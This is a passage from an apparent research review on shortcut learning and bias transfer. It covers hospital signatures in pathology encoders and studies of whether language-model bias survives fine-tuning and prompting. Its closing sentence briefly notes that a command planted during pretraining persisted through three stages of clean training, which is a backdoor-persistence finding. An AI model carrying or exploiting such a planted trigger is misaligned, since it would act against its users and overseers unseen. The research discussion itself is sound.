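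Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to how the encoders learned than to their data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match it with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match different crops of a picture, and a person in the centre often appears in both crops. This resembles the mechanism that Hamidieh and colleagues tested, in which altering the pictures weakens the core feature. The explanation is plausible, but comparing released encoders can't confirm it, because CLIP also learned from different pictures than SimCLR and Barlow Twins did.

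### A change of resizing software

The same study examined PatchCore, a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing the features of a new photograph with stored features of flawless products. The features come from a frozen pretrained network. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths away fine noise, PatchCore's F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For toothbrushes, it fell from 0.89 to 0.64. With a blur added before the encoder in both training and testing, the score under the new resizing method was 0.96.

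This fits the earlier evidence that encoders respond to traces of image processing, but it doesn't show that PatchCore inherited the problem. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly, with no pretrained encoder, had its score fall from 0.92 to 0.80. Fine noise in the reference photographs can therefore cause the same kind of failure without pretraining.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

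Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Hospitals use different stains, scanners and procedures, which leave a recognisable signature in the images. The signature can become a shortcut if hospitals also send different mixes of cases, such as when a specialist cancer hospital supplies most of the tumours in a dataset.

Many pathology classifiers now rely on pathology foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained on tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models for hospital signatures, using slides of five cancer types from five medical centres. Twenty of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre were available, and each contributed 100 small image patches, ten from each of ten slides.

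The researchers fitted one logistic regression to predict the centre from the frozen representation and another to predict the cancer type. They also introduced a robustness index based on each patch's 50 nearest neighbours:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all patches. If a patch typically has 24 neighbours with the same cancer type and 30 from the same centre, the index is 0.8. These are the results for six of the encoders:

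| Encoder | Centre predicted correctly | Cancer type predicted correctly | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 93.2% | 72.7% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.2 |

The accuracies for the two Virchow encoders were measured with the shorter of two versions of their representations. Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1.

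Classifiers could predict the medical centre about equally well from Virchow2 and UNI embeddings, but the encoders' robustness indices were 1.2 and 0.88 respectively. The two measures can differ because a linear classifier can detect a signal too weak to affect which embeddings are nearest neighbours. The robustness index reflects the signal's scale, so it is probably a better guide than prediction accuracy to how much a probe will rely on the centre.

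Patches from the same slide can distort both measures. Each patch has nine others from its slide, and any that are among its neighbours match it in both centre and cancer type, which pulls the index towards 1. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept patches from the same slide together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, a classifier could recognise the slide instead of the centre or the cancer, which would make both accuracies too high.

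### From a readable signature to a wrong answer

To test whether the signature affected predictions of cancer type, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each misclassified patch, they counted how many of the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from the same centre as the patch. They included only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied equal numbers of patches, so chance would give one fifth. The share was higher than that with every encoder, and for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was over 95%.

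In this part of the test, the centre a patch came from was unrelated to whether it showed breast or colon cancer, so using the centre as a shortcut could not help on the target data. The errors came from the distances between patches in the encoder's embedding space. They are therefore evidence that the predictions relied on centre information, as well as that it could be read from the embeddings.

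A linear probe could in principle learn to ignore the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often misclassified because of their centre. They suggest that the centre affects both classifiers, but both would also be more likely to misclassify a patch with little recognisable tissue, whatever its centre. Changing a patch's stain without refitting any model would have been a more direct test.

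It is also unclear how much of the signature's influence comes from pretraining. Stains change the colours of an image, so an encoder with random weights might also place patches from the same centre close together. Testing an untrained encoder would have provided a baseline. The range of indices shows that the choice of encoder matters but does not explain why.

Patients also differ between hospitals, so a centre's signature could include real biological differences. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Filiot and colleagues that avoids this problem by applying different stains and scanners to the same slides. The encoders' representations changed substantially. Because the tissue was the same, the changes must have come from the staining and scanning.

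### When hospital and diagnosis go together

De Jong and colleagues did not vary how strongly centre and diagnosis were correlated. Kömen and colleagues studied the consequences for diagnosis more broadly with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. For each of 20 encoders, they measured the robustness index, how the representations clustered, and how much performance dropped on downstream tasks.

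According to a figure caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a linear probe on any of the encoders could identify the medical centre that most patches came from. None of the 20 encoders was fully robust, and their robustness varied widely. Encoders with a lower robustness index tended to generalise less well, and Kömen and colleagues found that weak robustness could cause serious diagnostic errors.

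analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a classifier that labelled a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had previously sent almost only healthy samples. The classifier relied on a shortcut to which both the encoder and the target data contributed. The encoder made the hospital easy to recognise, and in the training samples that hospital was correlated with healthy tissue. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

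*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports figures from the preprint of the PathoROB study. The 20 encoders had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. These scores are on a different scale from those of de Jong and colleagues. Encoders with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. More data may not be the cause, since the encoders trained on the most data may also be newer and use better training methods.

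An encoder's robustness seems to be fairly consistent across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces a different measure and applies it to 20 encoders on three benchmarks. The rankings on different benchmarks correlated at about 0.90. By contrast, when Ramos and colleagues measured social biases in CLIP encoders, the ranking could change with the subject of the photographs. Hospital signatures may be more consistent because stains and scanners affect the whole image, whatever tissue it shows.

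### Performance at unfamiliar hospitals

Another way to measure the practical harm is to train a classifier on data from some hospitals or scanners and test it on data from others. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* did this with ten encoders on two tasks. Classifiers that decided whether a whole slide contained a tumour remained highly accurate, but those that identified the type of tissue in small patches clearly lost accuracy. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes sources in training and testing, had not revealed this loss.

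Virchow2 and UNI2-h lost the least performance on the patches, while Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L lost the most. The results for Virchow2, UNI2-h and Phikon-v2 agree with the robustness indices of de Jong and colleagues, which came from different data and a different test. This agreement suggests that the index measures something relevant to new classifiers.

However, a classifier may perform worse at an unfamiliar hospital because of what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call poor extrapolation, rather than a shortcut. This could happen if a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the correlation between hospital and tissue while keeping the set of hospitals fixed.

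Editing the stain comes closer to directly measuring how much a classifier relies on it. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulated four staining conditions and tested 306 classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of tumours. Most used UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 or Virchow2 as their encoder. The classifiers' AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 and was only weakly related to robustness, with a correlation of −0.28, so choosing the most accurate classifier would not reliably select a robust one.

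This test keeps the tissue fixed and changes only the stain, so any differences in performance must come from the stain. It leaves out other parts of a hospital's signature, such as scanners and tissue preparation. It also doesn't isolate the encoder's contribution, because the classifier on top could amplify or reduce the encoder's response. Accuracy and robustness had a moderate negative correlation (−0.51) among classifiers built on UNI2-h, but no significant relationship among those built on H-Optimus-1.

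### Removing the signature

If changing only the encoder's output reduces reliance on the hospital, the original output must have contributed to that reliance. Kömen and colleagues tried two corrections that leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of the images before encoding, and batch correction adjusts the representations to reduce differences between centres. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining the two left some loss of performance between centres.

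De Jong and colleagues doubt that this kind of correction can remove the signature without side effects. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, the directions that encode the hospital will overlap with those that encode the disease, so removing the hospital directions will damage the encoding of the disease. Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same problem when they erased concepts from language models.

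Other researchers change the encoder itself. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights on strongly altered images. The adapted models showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information, and the researchers suggest that the adapted features may be more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning ten pathology encoders for robustness and evaluating them with PathoROB.

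Such pairs could provide the control missing from studies of hospital signatures. Phikon-v2 and its fine-tuned version, Phaet, share an architecture and original pretraining data, so they are much more alike than Phikon-v2 and Virchow2. A researcher could train the same type of classifier on each encoder, using slides in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated, and then test both classifiers on slides that reverse the correlation. If the Phaet classifier made fewer errors that followed the hospital, and both classifiers recognised the disease equally well on balanced slides, the difference in errors would measure how much reliance on hospital signatures came from the original encoder.

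## Whether bias measured in a language model predicts bias after adaptation

Researchers who study social bias in language models rarely have a matched pair of encoders like Phikon-v2 and Phaet. Instead, they measure an association in a pretrained model, such as a link between nurses and women, then adapt the model to a task and check whether the measurement predicts bias in the adapted model. They call bias in the pretrained model intrinsic or upstream, and bias in the adapted model extrinsic or downstream. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that upstream bias carries over into downstream bias.

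### The correlational design

Researchers calculate the correlation between bias before and after adaptation either across models or within one model. Across models, each pretrained model is one data point, and a high correlation means that less biased models tend to produce less biased systems. Within one model, each data point is an occupation, nationality or other item. A high correlation then means that the items with the most bias before adaptation also tend to have the most afterwards, but it doesn't show that choosing another model would reduce bias.

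Both designs can show a correlation even when the classifier inherits no bias from the pretrained model. Suppose a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation learns its gender bias entirely from its target data, in which most nurses are women. The pretraining text probably contains the same pattern, because both describe the same society. If the patterns in the two datasets correlate at 0.8, the pretrained model's bias will also correlate at 0.8 with the classifier's bias.

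Comparing models can also lead to the opposite error, which is to miss bias that classifiers do inherit. If every available model links nurses with women about equally strongly, and every classifier inherits the link, there may be no correlation across models because they barely differ. Correlation also doesn't show whether adaptation shrinks the bias. If adaptation halves the bias for every occupation, the correlation across occupations within that model is still 1.

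Comparisons across models usually include only a few models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to classify biographies. The bias of the resulting classifiers correlated strongly with some intrinsic measures and less with others. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so differences between the measures could easily be due to chance.

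### Turning the bias of word embeddings up and down

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, deliberately changed the intrinsic bias. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. To measure bias, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which starts from the association of a word w with male words a and female words b:

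association(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.5 with male words and 0.3 with female ones, its association is +0.2. WEAT compares the associations of two sets of words, such as career and family words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation.

The researchers raised or lowered this score either by removing up to 5% of the training text to change how often women appeared with stereotypical words, or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then trained systems on the frozen vectors to detect hate speech or to work out which person a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution).

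Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the downstream task held in every condition. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with gender bias in coreference for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT was compared with the difference in recall between hate speech aimed at men and at women. The correlation was moderate and positive when the finished vectors were edited, but moderate and negative when the training text was changed, so the pooled results showed no relationship. Spanish hate speech detection showed no overall positive trend for bias against women or migrants.

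The embeddings were frozen, so training could not have overwritten them. The choice of embedding seems to have affected bias that WEAT scores did not predict. With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. A weak correlation with one bias score is therefore not evidence that the encoder has no effect.

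Part of the problem was that WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy, on the coreference test.

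Using the same dataset to measure intrinsic and downstream bias can also exaggerate how well one predicts the other. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several downstream measures when they shared a dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure was calculated on another dataset, so it may have reflected the shared dataset as much as a general property of the model.

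### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on two tasks. The first was to classify more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, into 28 occupations. The second was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussions, where a classifier may wrongly flag harmless comments because they contain a word such as "gay".

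For occupations, they measured upstream bias by how much naming the occupation changed the probability of each pronoun:

upstream bias = log(p_she/π_she) − log(p_he/π_he)

p is the probability with the occupation named, and π is the probability with it hidden. If naming "nurse" triples the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the bias is log 3 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.8. The downstream measure was the rate at which the classifier recognised an occupation in women's biographies, divided by the rate in men's. For comments, the upstream measure was how negative RoBERTa's completions were for each identity term, and the downstream measure was the false alarm rate.

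Upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues then used regression to account for the fine-tuning data, which they measured by the share of women in each occupation or the share of toxic comments among those that mention each identity term.

| Task | Upstream coefficient alone | With fine-tuning data included | Variance explained alone | With fine-tuning data included |
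|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.043 | −0.068 | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| Comments | 0.569 | 0.568 | 7.3% | 29.2% |

For biographies, the positive relationship disappeared and even reversed, as expected if a pattern shared by the two datasets had caused it. The reversal is uncertain because the 140 observations came from only 28 occupations, each measured with five sentence templates.

For comments, however, the upstream coefficient hardly changed. Steed and colleagues conclude that bias in the fine-tuning data explains most of the correlation for both tasks, but these figures support that conclusion only for biographies. For comments, RoBERTa's existing associations helped predict false alarms even after accounting for the share of toxic comments.

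They also changed the model and the data directly. On biographies, a network trained from random weights instead of pretrained ones showed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained network (correlation 0.93), with an accuracy of 80.4% compared with 86.3%. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce most of the pattern. On comments, the correlation was 0.64, but the network without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one.

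Another attempt to remove RoBERTa's gender bias subtracted the part of each embedding that lay along estimated gender directions. Even at 50 times the standard strength, the pattern of bias after fine-tuning correlated at 0.96 with the original. But the subtraction may not have removed the gender association. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided methods that remove a gender direction because earlier work had found that words stay in the same clusters afterwards.

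The clearest evidence of inheritance came from deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained network's pattern of false alarms still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with 0.09 for a network without pretraining. RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. As with the yellow square, the model inherited from its encoder a response to a cue absent from the target data, and fine-tuning every layer did not remove it.

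Pretraining might have carried over a hostile association with "gay", or placed the word near others that still appeared in toxic comments. Either would count as inheritance as defined here, but the second also depends on the target data. Restoring even a few mentions of an identity term gave the network without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one.

### Invented nationalities in summaries

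Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found much stronger correlations in text summarisation. They took Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, leaving the stated nationality unchanged. When they renamed the sprinter Antoine Richard as Naoki Tsukahara, the summariser wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the article described him as an athlete from France.

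The models were BART and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. For the upstream measure, the researchers prompted each pretrained model with "[Name] is a citizen of" and recorded how often it selected the country associated with the name. For the downstream measure, they counted summaries that gave the new name's nationality instead of the nationality stated in the article.

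| Origin of the new name | BART links name to country | BART summaries with invented nationality | PEGASUS links name to country | PEGASUS summaries with invented nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

The rank correlation across individual countries was 0.81 for PEGASUS and either 0.80 or 0.83 for BART (the paper reports both). When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other news collections, it invented fewer nationalities, but the correlations were 0.91 and 0.94. The pattern therefore probably did not come from XSum alone.

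The comparison between BART and PEGASUS doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. BART associated names with countries more strongly, but PEGASUS copied longer passages, averaging 8.5 consecutive word pieces compared with BART's 2.0, which left fewer opportunities to invent a nationality. Context also affected how often BART invented a European nationality. It did so in 21% of summaries when the article was originally about an Asian or African person, but in 6% when the person was American or European.

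Training fewer of BART's weights reduced the errors:

| Weights trained on XSum | Invented nationalities, all names | Invented nationalities, Asian names | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9% | 27.1% | 36.4 |
| Small added modules (adapters) | 6.7% | 12.8% | 35.1 |
| Last decoder layer | 4.6% | 11.6% | 32.6 |

In the yellow-square experiment, the frozen encoder passed on more of the shortcut than the fully fine-tuned one. In the summarisation experiment, however, full fine-tuning produced the most errors, probably because it trained BART the most to write summaries that go beyond the article. The version with only the last layer trained also copied more of the text. Errors were distributed across countries in much the same way under each method. Fine-tuning therefore seems to affect how often the summariser invents a nationality, while associations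 from pretraining seem to affect which nationality it invents.

Results from attempts to reduce upstream bias also vary. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) reports promising results from reducing a model's bias before others fine-tune it. Steed and colleagues note that this method uses an intermediate round of fine-tuning, whereas they edited the embeddings directly, so the two methods may have changed the models to quite different degrees.

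### Extractability and counterexamples

An association score describes only the spurious feature. The theory of linear probes suggests that a prediction should also account for the core feature and the number of exceptions in the target data. Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested this idea in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They predicted which feature a classifier would use from how easily a probe could extract each feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence against the shortcut the target data contained.

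They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The first few labels take one bit each if the two possible labels are equally likely. A probe trained on those labels then predicts the next batch, and each label in that batch takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. The sender and receiver both retrain the probe after each batch, so a feature that is easy to learn has a short total description.

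Suppose 800 sentences have labels for two features. The core feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious one is whether the sentence contains a particular adverb. For simplicity, assume that the probe gives every correct label in a batch the same probability:

| Sentences | Probability, adverb | Bits, adverb | Probability, agreement | Bits, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
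| First 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| Next 200 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.80 | 64 |
| Last 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 127 | | 268 |

By the end of training, the probe predicts both features well, so its final accuracy is similar for both. But agreement takes about twice as many bits because the probe needs more examples to learn it. If both features fit the target labels, a classifier will probably learn the adverb first and need more counterexamples, such as ungrammatical sentences with the adverb, before it switches to agreement.

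Experiments on artificial sequences and natural language supported this prediction. Extractability and the evidence available in fine-tuning together correlated significantly with which feature the classifiers used. This is compatible with the results of amnesic probing, because amnesic probing tests what the original model uses, while Lovering and colleagues predicted what a new classifier would learn to use.

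To make such a prediction, a builder needs examples labelled for both features, so they must already know what the shortcut is. The prediction also rests on a correlation, and in the later feature-strength experiments, measurements on a frozen model predicted the behaviour of linear probes better than that of fully fine-tuned models.

### Prompting without changing the weights

People now often adapt language models by prompting, giving the model instructions or a few worked examples without changing its weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports high correlations between gender bias before and after prompting in models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studies the same families in more detail, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

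They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two people identified by occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it with "he" than with "she". If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% with "she", the bias is +50 points. They calculated the bias first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

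Biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations in every model. Using the same sentences in both formats avoids the mismatch between measures that affected earlier studies, but it also makes a high correlation more likely because the same network processes them both times. The result shows that a model's preferences are stable across formats. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and the result doesn't show that a differently pretrained model would have given less biased answers.

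The average size of the bias across occupations, ignoring its direction, gives a different picture:

| Model | Before prompting | With three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 points | 27.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 points | 25.7 points |

Prompting halved the bias of the largest model and moved Llama 3 8B from the most biased of the four models to the second least biased. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation across models, but these changes show that a model's bias can fall substantially even when the correlation within that model is 0.94.

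The effect of prompting Llama 3 8B also depended on whether the sentence was ambiguous. When the sentence made clear which person the pronoun referred to, a prompt without examples reduced the bias from 27.7 to 7.3 points. When the pronoun could refer to either person, the bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7 points. Pretrained associations thus continued to determine the model's choice when the input provided no better basis for one.

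The models in these main comparisons had already been through instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, so the researchers also tested Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B from before that step. The patterns of bias before and after instruction tuning correlated at 0.99 and 0.98. The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. This comparison comes closer to testing inheritance because instruction tuning changes the weights, but it still lacks a version pretrained without the association.

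Examples in the prompt can act somewhat like target data. Llama 3 8B's average bias fell from 27.8 points with no examples to 15.1 with 100 examples that contradicted occupational stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations. The correlation with its original bias was still 0.91, so the examples reduced the bias without greatly changing which occupations had the most.

A stronger prompt could reverse the pattern. When the prompt began with statements that reversed the stereotypes for most members of each occupation, the correlation became −0.47 and the average bias fell to 9.3 points. Unrelated statements, such as one that all people are alive, had almost no effect. When the statements reversed the stereotypes for all members of each occupation, the pattern also reversed in Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, but the correlation in Falcon 40B stayed at 0.87.

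Correlations were less consistent for other kinds of bias. On a question-answering benchmark, they were at least 0.98 for age but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. More recently, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Its review of earlier work notes that intrinsic measures can disagree, and that changing a bias score may not change downstream behaviour.

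### Selection bias in pretraining

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) argue more broadly that selection bias in pretraining data enters a language model and propagates to all its later predictions. For example, most texts about smoking and disease describe smoking as harmful. If a logic puzzle states that smoking lowers the risk of an illness, a model may answer from that association instead of the puzzle's premises.

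In their causal model, the events in a question (e) and its logical structure (s) together produce the wording X, but only the structure determines the answer Y. They write the model's prediction as

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|s) · P(s|X) · P(e|X, s), summed over all e and s

and attribute the spurious influence of events to the last factor. But for any given s, that factor sums to 1 over all events, so it drops out of the equation. Events can still mislead the model through P(s|X), if familiar words make it infer the wrong logical structure. To represent the transfer of pretraining bias, Gui and Ji then add an unobserved common cause to their model. The propagation is therefore an assumption of the analysis and not something it proves.

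Their experiments offer some indirect support. They replaced the events in each question with random letters and fine-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on 100 examples. On two reasoning benchmarks, these models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones and some larger models. This suggests that familiar event names interfere with reasoning. But replacing the names also prevents the model from learning new shortcuts during fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the problem came from pretraining.

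Other evidence suggests, more narrowly, that some biases come from pretraining. The toxicity classifier's response to deleted identity terms is hard to explain without pretraining, and the nationalities BART invented probably came from pretraining too. But for biographies, a network without pretraining reproduced almost the whole pattern of gender bias, so an association that appears in both the pretrained model and the finished classifier need not come from pretraining.

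### Why these results can differ from the image experiments

The image experiments that found persistent shortcuts compared encoders with and without a planted association. The yellow-square experiment tested the same cue before and after transfer. Most of the language studies compare bias scores, which can fail to measure the feature a classifier uses. For example, a WEAT score for career words has little direct connection with mistakes in hate speech detection.

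Target sets also differ greatly in size. In Wang and Russakovsky's gender-pretraining study, the choice of encoder stopped mattering for two attributes once the target set had a few thousand photographs. Steed and colleagues had more than 400,000 biographies, so it is not surprising that pretraining made little difference to the pattern of bias in their study. Wang and Russakovsky consider their results similar to those of the language studies that attribute more of the bias to the fine-tuning data than to pretraining.

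The difference between full fine-tuning and linear probing explains only some of the disagreement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found weak correlations with frozen embeddings, while Ladhak and colleagues found strong ones after full fine-tuning. It may matter more whether the target data counteract the association. Biographies provide thousands of examples of women and men in the same occupation, whereas ordinary news summaries may contain few examples that would train BART not to infer nationality from a name.

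Finally, none of the language studies pretrained a model with and without a chosen association. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues came closest by changing the text used to train their embeddings, but they removed less than 5% of it, and the embeddings were much simpler than a modern language model. When researchers do plant an association in pretraining, it can persist strongly in language models too, as the computer command did through three stages of clean training.
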